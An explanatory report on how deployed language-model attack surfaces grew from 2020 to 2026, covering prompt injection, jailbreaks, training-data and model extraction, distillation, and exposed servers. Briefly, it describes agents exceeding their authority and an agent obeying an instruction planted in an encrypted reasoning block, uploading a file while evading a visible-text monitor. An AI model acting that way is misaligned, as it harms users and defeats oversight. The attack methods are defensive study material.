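# How the attack surface of deployed language models changed, 2020 to 2026

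## What a deployed language model exposes, and how to map it

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of words and produces the words likely to come next. With enough training, this lets it answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. A deployed model is one connected to users, and usually to other things such as a company's documents, an email account or a computer's command line. The attack surface of such a system (some writers say threat surface) is the set of points where someone without authority can put something in, take something out or make the system act.

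In 2020 the attack surface was small. A customer sent text to an endpoint, the network address where a model accepts requests, and the model returned text. By 2026 many deployments were agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result before choosing the next.

The difference matters because a bad output can now reach other systems. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The survey therefore studies the whole system, including its prompts, document stores, tools, monitoring and human operators. A map of the attack surface needs to cover the same system, because it is hard to judge whether a model is secure without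 knowing what it can access.

### One sequence of tokens

Most of what is peculiar about these systems comes from how a model receives its input. Software splits all text into tokens, words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. The application assembles the context window, the single sequence of tokens a model reads before it answers. The developer's instructions (the system prompt) usually go in first. The conversation so far follows, along with the user's latest request, any documents the application has fetched and the results of any tools the model has called.

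Markers usually show where each part of the input begins, and developers train their models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the extra weight is a learned tendency, so neither enforces a boundary the way an operating system can between a program and the file it opens.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, explains that language models are useful because they follow instructions, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. A model asked to summarise a web page can therefore end up following instructions written in the page. Willison named this prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Both attacks work because the system treats data as instructions, but the fix for SQL injection does not carry over,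 because it relies on sending the command and the data separately and a language model receives both through a single channel.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes the same fault as a failure to rank sources by trust. In a typical deployment, the developer's instructions should take priority over the operator's, and the operator's over the user's, with anything from the environment (web pages, files, tool results) coming last. Most agent software nonetheless gives text from the environment high trust. Chu calls this principal trust inversion and traces every attack on tool use in the surveyed papers to it. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Several such boundaries meet in the context window, where nothing separates more trusted text from less trusted text.

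### Jailbreaks and injections

Three terms cover most attacks on the context window, and people often confuse them. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break its developer's safety rules. Direct prompt injection is user input that overrides the instructions of the application's developer. Indirect prompt injection consists of instructions that a third party has planted in content the model reads on a user's behalf.

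Suppose a shop runs an assistant. A user who talks it into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it. A user who types a message that makes it ignore the shop's limit on discounts has used direct injection. Someone who hides instructions in a product review, so that the assistant misdirects the next customer who asks about that product, has used indirect injection. The user is the attacker in the first two cases and the victim in the third.

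Writers disagree about where to draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection, or the goal of one. Willison keeps them apart and would reserve "injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content, because developers who think the two are the same tend to conclude that the problem is a vendor's embarrassment over a rude or dangerous answer, and doesn't concern them. The separation is worth keeping when mapping an attack surface, because the defences differ. Natanzi and Tang list refusal training, output filters and rate limits as defences against a hostile user. For hostile content, they list labels that record where a text came from, isolation of that text from the rest of the context, and tight limits on what the model may do.

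### How the surface grew

The table lists the components in roughly the order deployments acquired them. The years show approximately when each component reached commercial products; research versions are often older. A vulnerability class is a group of weaknesses with the same cause.

| From | Component added | What became reachable | Main vulnerability class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Text endpoint | Model outputs, text memorised in training, the paying account | Extraction of data and models; stolen access |
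| 2022 | Public chat products with hidden developer instructions | Those instructions, and the developer's safety rules | Jailbreaks; direct prompt injection |
| 2023 | Retrieval from the web and private files; memory across sessions from 2024 | Private documents; one person's answers, through text that another person wrote | Indirect prompt injection; poisoned documents and memories |
| 2023 | Function calling and plugins; the Model Context Protocol from late 2024 | Outside services, with the user's or operator's permissions | Confused deputy; poisoned tools |
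| 2023 | Image and audio input; control of screens from late 2024 | Channels that text filters do not read; sites where the user is logged in | Injection through images, sound and interfaces |
| 2023 | Code interpreters; coding agents with a command line from 2025 | Files, keys, packages and networks around the running code | Unsafe code execution; sandbox escape; malicious packages |
| 2025 | Groups of agents, and protocols between them | Every agent that trusts a message from a compromised one | Forged or infected messages |
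| 2026 | Swarms on long tasks with little supervision | Systems outside the assigned task | Agents that exceed their authority with no outside attacker |

Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means fetching documents from a store and adding them to the context window before the model answers. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. A sandbox is an environment, often a container or virtual machine, that limits what running code can reach. A swarm is a large set of agents that work on a shared goal and exchange messages or files.

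The crowding around 2023 reflects the arrival of structured function calling, which *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) dates to that year. Function calling let a model call an outside program in a consistent, machine-readable format, and plugins and app stores developed alongside it. Each connection still needed its own adapter code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed much of that work by giving servers a standard way to describe their tools to a model and run them. Related protocols then did something similar for messages between agents. Reports of attacks grew over the same period. Willison's list of products in which researchers had shown data theft by prompt injection runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator, an agent that controls a browser, in February 2025.

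Each row of the table adds to the ones above it rather than replacing them. An agent with a browser and a shell still has an endpoint that a thief can use with a stolen key, and a system prompt that a patient user can extract. New components also give older weaknesses new consequences. A jailbreak produces forbidden text in a chatbot without tools, but Natanzi and Tang observe that in a connected agent it can become a command to write, send or execute. They also describe attacks that chain across rows, in which an attacker poisons a document, disguises the instructions with unusual characters, waits for the retrieval system to fetch it, and then has the model reveal its prompt and call a tool that has more permissions than it needs.

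### Drawing the map

A usable map shows what is worth protecting, who can write to each input, what the model is authorized to do, where data can leave the system, and what persists after the conversation ends.

A map of the attack surface starts with the assets at risk. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on agent security, lists the sensitive data an agent can reach, the credentials it holds, the machines and cloud accounts it runs on, and the integrity of its own behaviour. Where an asset sits matters as much as what it is, because a control on one place does little for the others. A customer's address, for example, may be in the model's weights, the context window, a document store, logs, long-term memory or a tool's output. Natanzi and Tang give the example that a defence against leaks of memorised training data does not stop a search index from returning documents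 the user has no right to see. They also advise developers to treat the system prompt as configuration that someone may recover, which makes it the wrong place for a password.

The next step is to list, for each input, the parties who can put text into it. Dehghantanha distinguishes five kinds of adversary. An outside attacker uses the system like any other user. A malicious content provider controls a web page, document or data feed that the agent may read, and doesn't need to access the system directly. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a package, plugin or model file before the operator installs it. An insider has access to configuration, prompts or secrets. The fifth kind has taken over an outside service that the agent relies on, such as an email account. Chu also lists peer agents, whose messages carry whatever trust their role confers. Natanzi and Tang separate casual users from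 those who send many queries and adapt to the responses, which matters when setting rate limits.

These are roles, and one person can play several. An attacker may begin as an ordinary user to learn how the assistant behaves, then poison a public page and wait. The access an attacker needs also varies. Anyone who can publish a page the agent might read can plant instructions in it, while corrupting a closed document store takes write access to it. "The knowledge base" is therefore too coarse an entry for a map. A product page that only staff can edit and one with customer reviews at the bottom should have separate entries, even though they look identical to the retrieval software.

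Maps tend to overstate an agent's legitimate authority because people take a working service account and successful requests as proof that the agent is doing what it should. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may open a system without settling which actions the agent may take there, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf it acts. An agent's authority can be excessive in separate ways. A tool for reading mail may also be able to delete it, an account that needs one customer's record may have access to every customer's, and an agent may be able to issue refunds of any size without approval.

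Dehghantanha's working assumption is that the model is an untrusted generator of code and may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is harsh but seems right for mapping an attack surface. In the worst case, then, anyone who can write to any of the agent's inputs can use every permission the agent holds. Few permission reviews start from this worst case, and it changes the answer to questions such as whether the support assistant should be able to look up staff salaries.

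Exfiltration means moving private data out of a system to an unauthorised recipient, and the possible routes are hard to list in full. Email is the obvious one. Willison also includes any request to a web address, even one that only loads an image, and any link the user is offered, because the address itself can carry data. Data can also leave through records that outsiders can read. He cites a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, that could read public issues written by anyone, read private repositories, and publish proposed changes that could contain private material, so this one tool gave an attacker everything needed to steal data.

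An attack's persistence determines how much work remains after someone notices it. Dehghantanha records persistence for each point of entry. A malicious prompt lasts for the session, a poisoned document lasts as long as the index does, and a stolen token works until somebody revokes it. Malicious code can stay in a workspace, and a compromised supplier can reintroduce the attack with each update. Chu sorts attacks by the gap between planting and harm: none, within one session, across sessions, or not bounded by sessions. The last class covers triggers trained into the model's weights and slow drift with no single payload. Cross-session attacks are hard to investigate because the planting looks like a normal write to memory, the harm looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

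These answers provide what is needed to map the attack paths. Dehghantanha uses a directed graph whose nodes are stages of the system and whose edges show the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs. A path might run from a hostile web page to a tool command to an altered file. Defenders can use the graph to find an edge that a control can cut.

### What the published checklists help one find

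Several organisations and authors have published lists that a map can be checked against. The best known come from OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers. It keeps one top-ten list for language model applications and another for agents. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. NIST, the US standards institute, maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Natanzi and Tang's survey and Chu's survey are academic attempts to organise the whole field.

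| Checklist | How it sorts | What it helps one find |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language models | Ten ranked risks | A familiar risk that nobody in the organisation owns |
| OWASP, agents | Ten risks specific to agents | Hijacked goals, poisoned memory, unsafe messages between agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Steps of an attack that monitoring would miss |
| NIST taxonomy | Attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities | Attacks on training, and differences in vocabulary between teams |
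| Natanzi and Tang | Eight stages, from data collection to maintenance | Weaknesses that entered before launch or with an update |
| Chu | Seven layers, crossed with four lengths of delay | Layers with no control of their own; delayed attacks |

OWASP's 2026 list for language models, in the order SC Media gives, starts with prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means more tools, permissions or independence than the task needs. Next come the supply chain, poisoned data or models, runaway resource consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the vector store (the numerical index used for retrieval), and careless handling of outputs by applications. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises designers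 to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to constrain what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. The mapping procedure above rests on a similar assumption. The ranking is a poor guide to what to work on first, since a local deployment may have no vector store and a great deal of agency.

The agent list, FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, covers risks that the other list covers only thinly. Its entries include memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and the exploitation of people's trust in an agent. The last is easy to leave off a technical diagram because the point of failure is the person who clicks "approve".

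Both OWASP lists name risks but don't specify where in a system to put the control, which is Chu's objection to sorting by type of attack. Chu instead uses seven layers: the foundation model, its reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of installed packages and servers, and governance. Two real incidents, theft of email through a malicious MCP server and code execution through a project file in GitHub Copilot, had the same label in an older OWASP edition. Chu assigns the first to the ecosystem layer, where the defence is to check what one installs, and the second to tool execution, where the defence is to isolate what a tool returns.

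Chu also offers a formal argument that defences do not transfer between layers. Let R_i be the kind of data in which attacks on layer i appear, and suppose that R_i and R_j have nothing in common. Take a defence d that reads only R_i, and an attack a whose payload lies entirely in R_j. The input to d is then the same with or without the attack, so d detects a no more often than chance would have it:

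Pr(d detects a) = the baseline rate without d.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise, and real payloads often pass through several layers. For example, a poisoned memory becomes ordinary tokens once the application loads it into the context window, where a token filter may catch it. The proposition is more useful as a reminder to check what data each control reads.

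Chu also used the grid to survey the research, placing 116 papers in its 28 cells. Some papers belong in several cells, so there are 144 assignments in all. The six cells that combine the top three layers with the two longest delays make up about a fifth of the grid but hold only nine assignments, or 6.3%. Seven cells contained no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks. One person did all the coding, and the search left out most vendor advisories and conference talks. The grid therefore shows where academics have published, which is only loosely related to where a given deployment is weak. An empty cell still suggests that nobody offers a tested defence.

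### Counting the ways out

A list of a system's parts does not show which combinations are dangerous. Willison's "lethal trifecta" identifies the worst one, an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can place an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, however easily the model is fooled. That is more dependable than using a product that detects injections, since Willison argues that a detector that catches 95% of attacks would count as a failure in ordinary web security. He also warns that MCP encourages people to assemble the trifecta by accident, from tools that each looked safe alone.

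Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for designers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all of them in one session should not run unattended. At a minimum, its actions must be approved by a person or another reliable check.

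Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. Its designers could drop [A] and let it read only mail from trusted senders, drop [B] and run it in a test environment with no real data, or restrict [C] so that it sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each option limits the assistant, and one that ignores mail from strangers is of little use. Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through. For instance, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

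Property [C] is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes changes of state, so the rule covers deleted files and unwanted payments as well as data theft. How much damage an agent with only [A] and [C] can do depends on how broadly "sensitive systems" in [B] is read. Meta acknowledges that a design that follows the rule can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it, and that the rule supplements the older principle of granting the least privilege a task needs.

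The rule's wording does not settle how to treat memory. The rule counts properties within a session, and a new session starts with a fresh context window. But an agent with long-term memory may load into that window something it wrote after reading a hostile page in an earlier session. Chu's cross-session attacks work this way. A cautious mapper should count such a memory as an untrusted input, which means a session that loads it has [A] even if it seems not to.

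Neither Willison nor Meta counts paths, but the trifecta makes the counting simple. Call a complete theft path one untrusted source, one private store and one exit. If any source can influence access to any store, and data from any store can reach any exit, then

paths = sources × stores × exits.

An office assistant might read three sources (web pages, incoming email and shared documents), search four stores (a mailbox, a calendar, a file store and a customer database), and have two exits (sending email and requesting web addresses). That gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 paths from a source through a store to an exit. Blocking web requests leaves 3 × 4 × 1 = 12. Removing one source instead would leave 16, and removing one store would leave 18. Removing one item from a group of n eliminates 1/n of the paths, so removing it from the smallest group eliminates the most, and in practice the smallest group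 is often the exits. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed the flaws on his list by closing the exit.

The number counts the available paths but doesn't measure how likely an attack is. One path through unrestricted web requests may be worth more to a thief than ten others together. If an attacker needs only one path, cutting the count from 24 to 12 doesn't halve the risk. The count also leaves out harm without theft, such as a wrongly issued refund. It is useful for showing how much exposure a new connector adds. A fifth private store in the original assistant would add six paths, though whoever approved it probably thought of it as one change.

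### A retailer's support assistant

The running example is an invented garden furniture retailer. In 2020 it rents access to a text-only language model. Support staff type short notes, such as "bench delayed, apologise, offer Tuesday", and the model drafts a reply. An employee reads and corrects the draft, then sends it from an ordinary mailbox. Over the next six years the retailer adds a public chat window, then retrieval of product pages and past cases with a memory of returning customers, then tools for orders and refunds. After that, the assistant starts to accept photographs of damaged goods, then to run code to analyse complaints, and finally to work with other agents that handle stock and delivery.

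The assets on the first map are the notes, which sometimes contain a customer's name, and the key that lets the retailer's software use the endpoint. Only staff write to the input. The model can only produce drafts, and a person reviews each one. Data leaves the retailer only to reach the company that runs the model, which may keep it in its logs for some time. There are no theft paths because the context window contains no untrusted source. The remaining exposure is the key, since anyone who holds it can use the endpoint at the retailer's expense.

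## The model endpoint: leaked data, copied models and stolen access

With the text-only endpoints of 2020, an attacker with a paid account could do little but send text and read the answers. Attackers therefore targeted the text the model had learned from and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Leakage through outputs was the main vulnerability class, and it still matters in 2026.

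### Text memorised in training

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that large models memorise some passages of their training text, even when their average error on new text is close to their average error on training text. Many researchers had taken this small difference to mean that large models memorised very little. But training rewards a model for predicting its training text, and the surest way to predict a sentence is to memorise it.

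They attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages linked from Reddit. The model and its sources were public, so the experiment exposed little that a web search would not have found. The team had GPT-2 write 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each, in three batches of 200,000. The first batch had no prompt. For the second, the team raised the randomness for the first 20 tokens to produce more unusual openings. For the third, it supplied the first five to ten tokens from web pages it had scraped.

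Most of the output was ordinary invention, and the team needed a way to guess which passages GPT-2 was reciting. The starting point was perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a passage of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(token i, given the tokens before it) ).

Low perplexity means that the model gave nearly every token a high probability. That alone is a poor sign of memorisation, because a phrase repeated fifty times is also easy to predict. Of 100 passages chosen this way from the first batch, only nine contained memorised text. Better scores compared GPT-2's perplexity with another measure, such as the perplexity of a smaller version of GPT-2 or the passage's compressed size under zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. If a passage has low perplexity but zlib can barely shrink it, repetition doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicts it so well, and it was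 probably in the training data. When the zlib comparison was used to choose 100 passages from the batch seeded from the web, 67 were memorised.

The team ranked each of the three batches by six scores, which made 18 rankings. They inspected 100 passages from near the top of each ranking, 1,800 in all. Of these, 604 contained verbatim training text, which OpenAI helped confirm against the original data. Much of it was news, log files and licence terms, but 46 passages named individuals outside the news and 32 held contact details. Some of the extracted text had appeared in just one training document. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorised more than smaller ones.

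The scores had picked the candidates and nobody checked the other 598,200 passages, so one third is not the rate at which GPT-2 leaked. All six scores need the probability that the model assigns to each token. If an endpoint returns only text, an attacker has a harder time telling memorised text from invented text. The model can still recite memorised text, even without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found a memorised passage among the roughly 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

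The strongest remedies apply during training. A developer can remove duplicated documents, or use differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. Differential privacy slows training and usually makes the model less accurate. A company that rents a finished model can't apply either remedy to the original training. But if it fine-tunes the model (continues the training on its own examples), it chooses those examples and can usually remove customers' names and addresses first.

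### Measuring a model from the outside

Model extraction means copying a model, or part of one, by querying it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the exact width of commercial models and, for some, nearly all of the last layer. The attack works because a model's output scores (logits) over many queries form a matrix whose rank normally equals the model's width.

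Just before it chooses a token, a model has boiled the prompt p down to a list of h numbers, the hidden state g(p). The last layer multiplies this by a matrix W to give one score, called a logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W g(p), where W has l rows and h columns.

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h is typically a few thousand. So although z is a very long list, every z the model can produce is a mixture of the same h columns of W.

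Suppose, for example, that h = 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens, with the rows of W being (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The hidden state (1, 2) gives the logits (1, 2, 3, 4), and (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 4, 7). A third prompt with hidden state (5, 0) gives (5, 0, 5, 10), which is twice the second list minus the first. Someone who saw only the logits would find that every later list is also a combination of the first two, and could conclude that h is 2 without seeing a hidden state or any entry of W.

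For a real model, the attacker sends n different prompts and places the resulting logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then

Q = W H, where the columns of H are the n hidden states.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. Since W has only h columns, the rank of Q can't exceed h, and once n passes h it equals h, provided W and H both have full rank (which in practice they nearly always do). Rounding errors make the exact rank of Q useless, so the attacker instead calculates its singular values, which measure how much of Q lies along each direction, and looks for the point where they drop to the level of rounding error. For five of the six open models tested, this gave an estimate of h within one of the correct value. The exception was the small version of GPT-2, which nominally has 768 dimensions but measured 757, because it turned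 out to use only 757 of them.

The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix, so the attacker learns the last layer up to a change of coordinates.

No commercial service returned full logit vectors, but OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to make chosen tokens more or less likely. The team used the bias to push other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and then subtracted it from the results. With OpenAI's permission, it recovered the width of a model called ada (1,024) for about $1 and its final layer for about $4. Recovering the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The team estimated that extracting their final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right.

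OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper does not specify the changes, but it suggests defenses such as replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, adding noise to the logits, and refusing requests that use the bias and log probabilities together, a combination that makes the attack ten times cheaper. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, since the earlier layers are not linear, and no immediate practical harm from the theft of that layer. The episode is most useful as a warning about interfaces, because two harmless-looking options, offered for good reasons, together revealed something the company regarded as secret.

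### Training a copy on the answers

A competitor rarely needs a model's weights, because it can train its own model on the original's answers. This is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models, but using it on someone else's model usually breaks the terms of service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleged that the laboratories used resellers who spread requests over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts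 at a time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In some prompts, DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable training material. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

All of this is one company's account of its rivals. Anthropic names the kinds of evidence it used, including network addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies, but did not publish the records. It also used the post to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. The number of exchanges measures how much the laboratories asked, but it is weak evidence of how much their models improved as a result.

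*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that commentators responded by accusing Anthropic of similar conduct. In 2025, Anthropic had settled a lawsuit for $1.5 billion with authors who accused it of downloading their books from shadow libraries for training, and it faced a separate case over scraping Reddit. Critics argue that if training on other people's text is fair, it is odd to object when the text comes from Claude. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method, so its complaint has to rest on how the laboratories got access and what they used it for.

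For someone mapping an attack surface, that complaint raises two separate issues. Courts and contracts determine whether a competitor may learn from a model's answers. False accounts and ban evasion are access-control failures however the courts rule, and a provider has to deal with them even if it doesn't mind the copying.

### Encrypted reasoning blocks

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers hide it, partly because it is more useful for training a copy of the model than the answer alone, and partly because it may contain information the answer leaves out. But the model needs its earlier reasoning in later turns. To avoid storing it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypted the reasoning and sent it to the customer's software, which returned it with the next request.

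The encryption kept customers from reading or altering a block, but did much less to control where it could be used. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found in July 2026 that a block from one person's session worked in another person's, and often with a different model from the same provider. However, other Claude models could not use blocks from Claude Fable 5, and older GPT models could not use those from newer ones. Where reuse worked, the provider's servers decrypted the block for whichever model received it. A cheaper model with weaker safeguards could then reveal the reasoning of a better-protected one, so a stranger who found a block might be able to read it.

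Developers publish records of their agents' work on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where strangers can find them. The team collected 6,708 of these sessions and recovered text from 315,320 blocks. A language model acting as a judge found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials. These totals appear to include benchmark runs, in which the personal data belonged to invented people. The finds from real users' sessions included 62 API keys (strings that identify an account to a service), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Only 0.3% of the blocks held anything sensitive, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one such block.

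The team did not have the original reasoning to compare with its recovered text. On 120 programming problems, the recovered text had about as many tokens as the provider had billed for, which is good evidence that it was roughly complete but weaker evidence that every character of a password was right. Stronger evidence for the recovery is that 640 of 704 sensitive items from real users' sessions also appeared in the visible conversation. This also means that the encrypted blocks added only the other 64.

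Those 64 are still the worrying ones, because a careful user could not have caught them. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations. Others may have remained because the user could read and clean up only the visible text. Asking the agent to do the cleaning could make things worse, because its hidden reasoning would list the values it was about to remove.

The team also planted an instruction in an encrypted block and placed the block in a recorded session. When another user's agent resumed the session, it mistook the block for its own earlier thinking and uploaded a file to the attacker's server. A monitor that read only the visible conversation would have missed the instruction.

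The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported in May 2026 that blocks were interchangeable, but by his account the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. They acknowledged the later report, and by August the published attacks no longer worked. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers keep the reasoning on their own servers, or tie each block to one user and conversation so that it fails anywhere else. The second option complicates legitimate features, such as switching models halfway through a task. Neither option makes the reasoning fully secret, because some model still has to read it and a user can try to get that model to repeat it. Anyone who publishes agent records should delete the blocks first, including in old files, because a provider's fix doesn't retrieve copies that someone has already decoded.

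### How well the defences against copying work

Hiding the reasoning is one of several ways to make copying harder. A provider can also alter its answers so that a model trained on them learns less, mark them so that a copy can be identified, or check queries for signs of copying. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such defences in October 2026. Each attack had 1,000 queries to copy an open 72-billion-parameter model into a 7-billion-parameter one.

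The results depended heavily on the copying method. SeqKD, the simplest, trains the copy on the victim's answers to a fixed pool of ordinary prompts. QEDKS generates its own questions from a few seeds and follows up on the answers. SODA trains the copy to prefer the victim's answers to its own. The table gives each copy's average accuracy on six standard tests, with and without three defences that alter the victim's answers.

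| Answers used for training | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 57.6% | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| ADS | 56.8% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| DOGe | 56.6% | 63.8% | 57.5% |
| Trace Rewriting | 57.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% |

ADS had the largest effect, lowering the score of QEDKS's copy by 3.5 points. In two of the nine combinations, the copy scored slightly higher with the defence. The differences are small partly because of the test itself. In a separate experiment with another pair of models, SeqKD's copy scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000, so at this scale the copy may have gained little ability that a defence could remove. The results could be quite different for a campaign of 16 million exchanges.

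Marking the answers did no better. Radioactivity reported very strong evidence of its mark in a QEDKS copy trained on marked answers (p = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸), but nearly identical evidence in a copy trained on unmarked answers (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁸), so it must have been detecting something other than the mark. Another method, DuFFin, sends test questions to a suspect model and measures how often its answers agree with the victim's. It ranked copies above unrelated models in only a sixth of the comparisons, compared with the half expected from guessing. Three of the four "unrelated" models came from the victim's own Qwen family, which made the test hard, but a provider in a real dispute could easily face the same problem.

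Results differed most sharply for query monitoring. Two of the three detectors flagged every batch from QEDKS, whose questions resemble one another. On SeqKD's ordinary prompts, one of those two flagged nothing and the other flagged one batch in twenty. The detector that flagged no SeqKD batches had looked excellent a few months earlier, when Liu, Guo and Dong introduced it in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026).

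The detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a window of recent queries with past legitimate ones:

discrepancy = average similarity within the past queries + average similarity within the new ones − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

If both groups come from the same mixture of topics and styles, the terms roughly cancel. The detector raises an alarm when the discrepancy exceeds the 95th percentile of comparisons between legitimate batches. With windows of 1,500 queries, it flagged 0.3% of legitimate windows and every window containing only attack queries. It flagged 94% of windows in which a tenth of the queries were attacks, and 59% when a twentieth were.

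The October test used batches of 50, which gives any statistical method less data. But the bigger difficulty is probably that the detector looks for unusual questions, so a patient copier can avoid it by asking ordinary ones. That limit would apply to any monitor that examines only queries.

### Stolen keys and open servers

The simplest attack on an endpoint is to use it without paying. A thief with a stolen API key looks like the customer to the provider, so the customer risks being billed for the thief's usage and banned for the thief's abuse. Keys leak through code repositories, log files and, as the reasoning blocks showed, published agent sessions.

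Some servers accept requests without a key. Ollama is a free program for running open models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

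That number accumulated over 293 days, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. These hosts are more useful to a thief, because it is hard to run a spam campaign on a server that may disappear overnight. The thief gets text at no cost, with no provider watching for abuse, and the owner pays for the electricity. Many of the hosts are on home connections, whose addresses other websites tend to trust.

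Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. This shows that they support the format for calling tools, but does not establish that they are connected to other software, as SentinelLABS infers. A hobbyist who downloads a recent model may get that support without connecting anything to it. SentinelLABS rates the combination of tools, missing authentication and public exposure as the most severe risk it found, but how many of these servers could open a file or send a message is unknown. Owners can quickly find out whether their own server can, and should also check for flaws in the serving software, which fall under code execution.

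### Choices for an operator

Whether an operator rents a model or runs one, it decides what its endpoint returns. The safest default is to return only the finished text. Token probabilities and bias settings should stay off unless the application needs them, and customer-facing applications rarely do. If the provider returns reasoning blocks, the operator's server can keep them for the next request without sending them to the customer's browser or writing them to a shared log.

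Rate limits work well against a stolen key but badly against a network of accounts. Suppose the retailer from the running example normally sends requests for 480 drafts a day and caps its key at 600. A thief can then use only about 120 a day before the key stops working. That alerts the staff, but it also means they have to write their own replies. In the campaign Anthropic reported, 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, or roughly 700 each, which many honest customers would exceed. A per-account limit high enough for those customers would not have stopped the campaign.

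To stop attackers who use many accounts, a provider has to make each new account harder to get. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters used most. Such checks also slow down real students and start-ups, and a reseller with a steady supply of borrowed identities can partly offset the added difficulty. A self-hosted model needs a much more basic identity check, in which the server accepts only requests that carry a valid credential. If only one machine needs the server, it should not be reachable from outside.

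Traffic monitoring is worthwhile mainly for operators with a lot of traffic and someone to review the alarms. Suppose 5% of the queries are attacks in ten out of 10,000 windows of traffic. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, the detector would catch about six of those ten windows and raise about 30 false alarms, so an analyst would review five false alarms for every real one. That may be tolerable for a provider that has a model to protect.

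The retailer in 2020 doesn't own the model and has nothing to gain from looking for people who copy it. It needs a much simpler monitor that compares the number of requests on its key with the number of drafts its staff asked for. If the two don't match, the retailer should revoke the key and issue a new one.

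## The prompt: direct injection and jailbreaks

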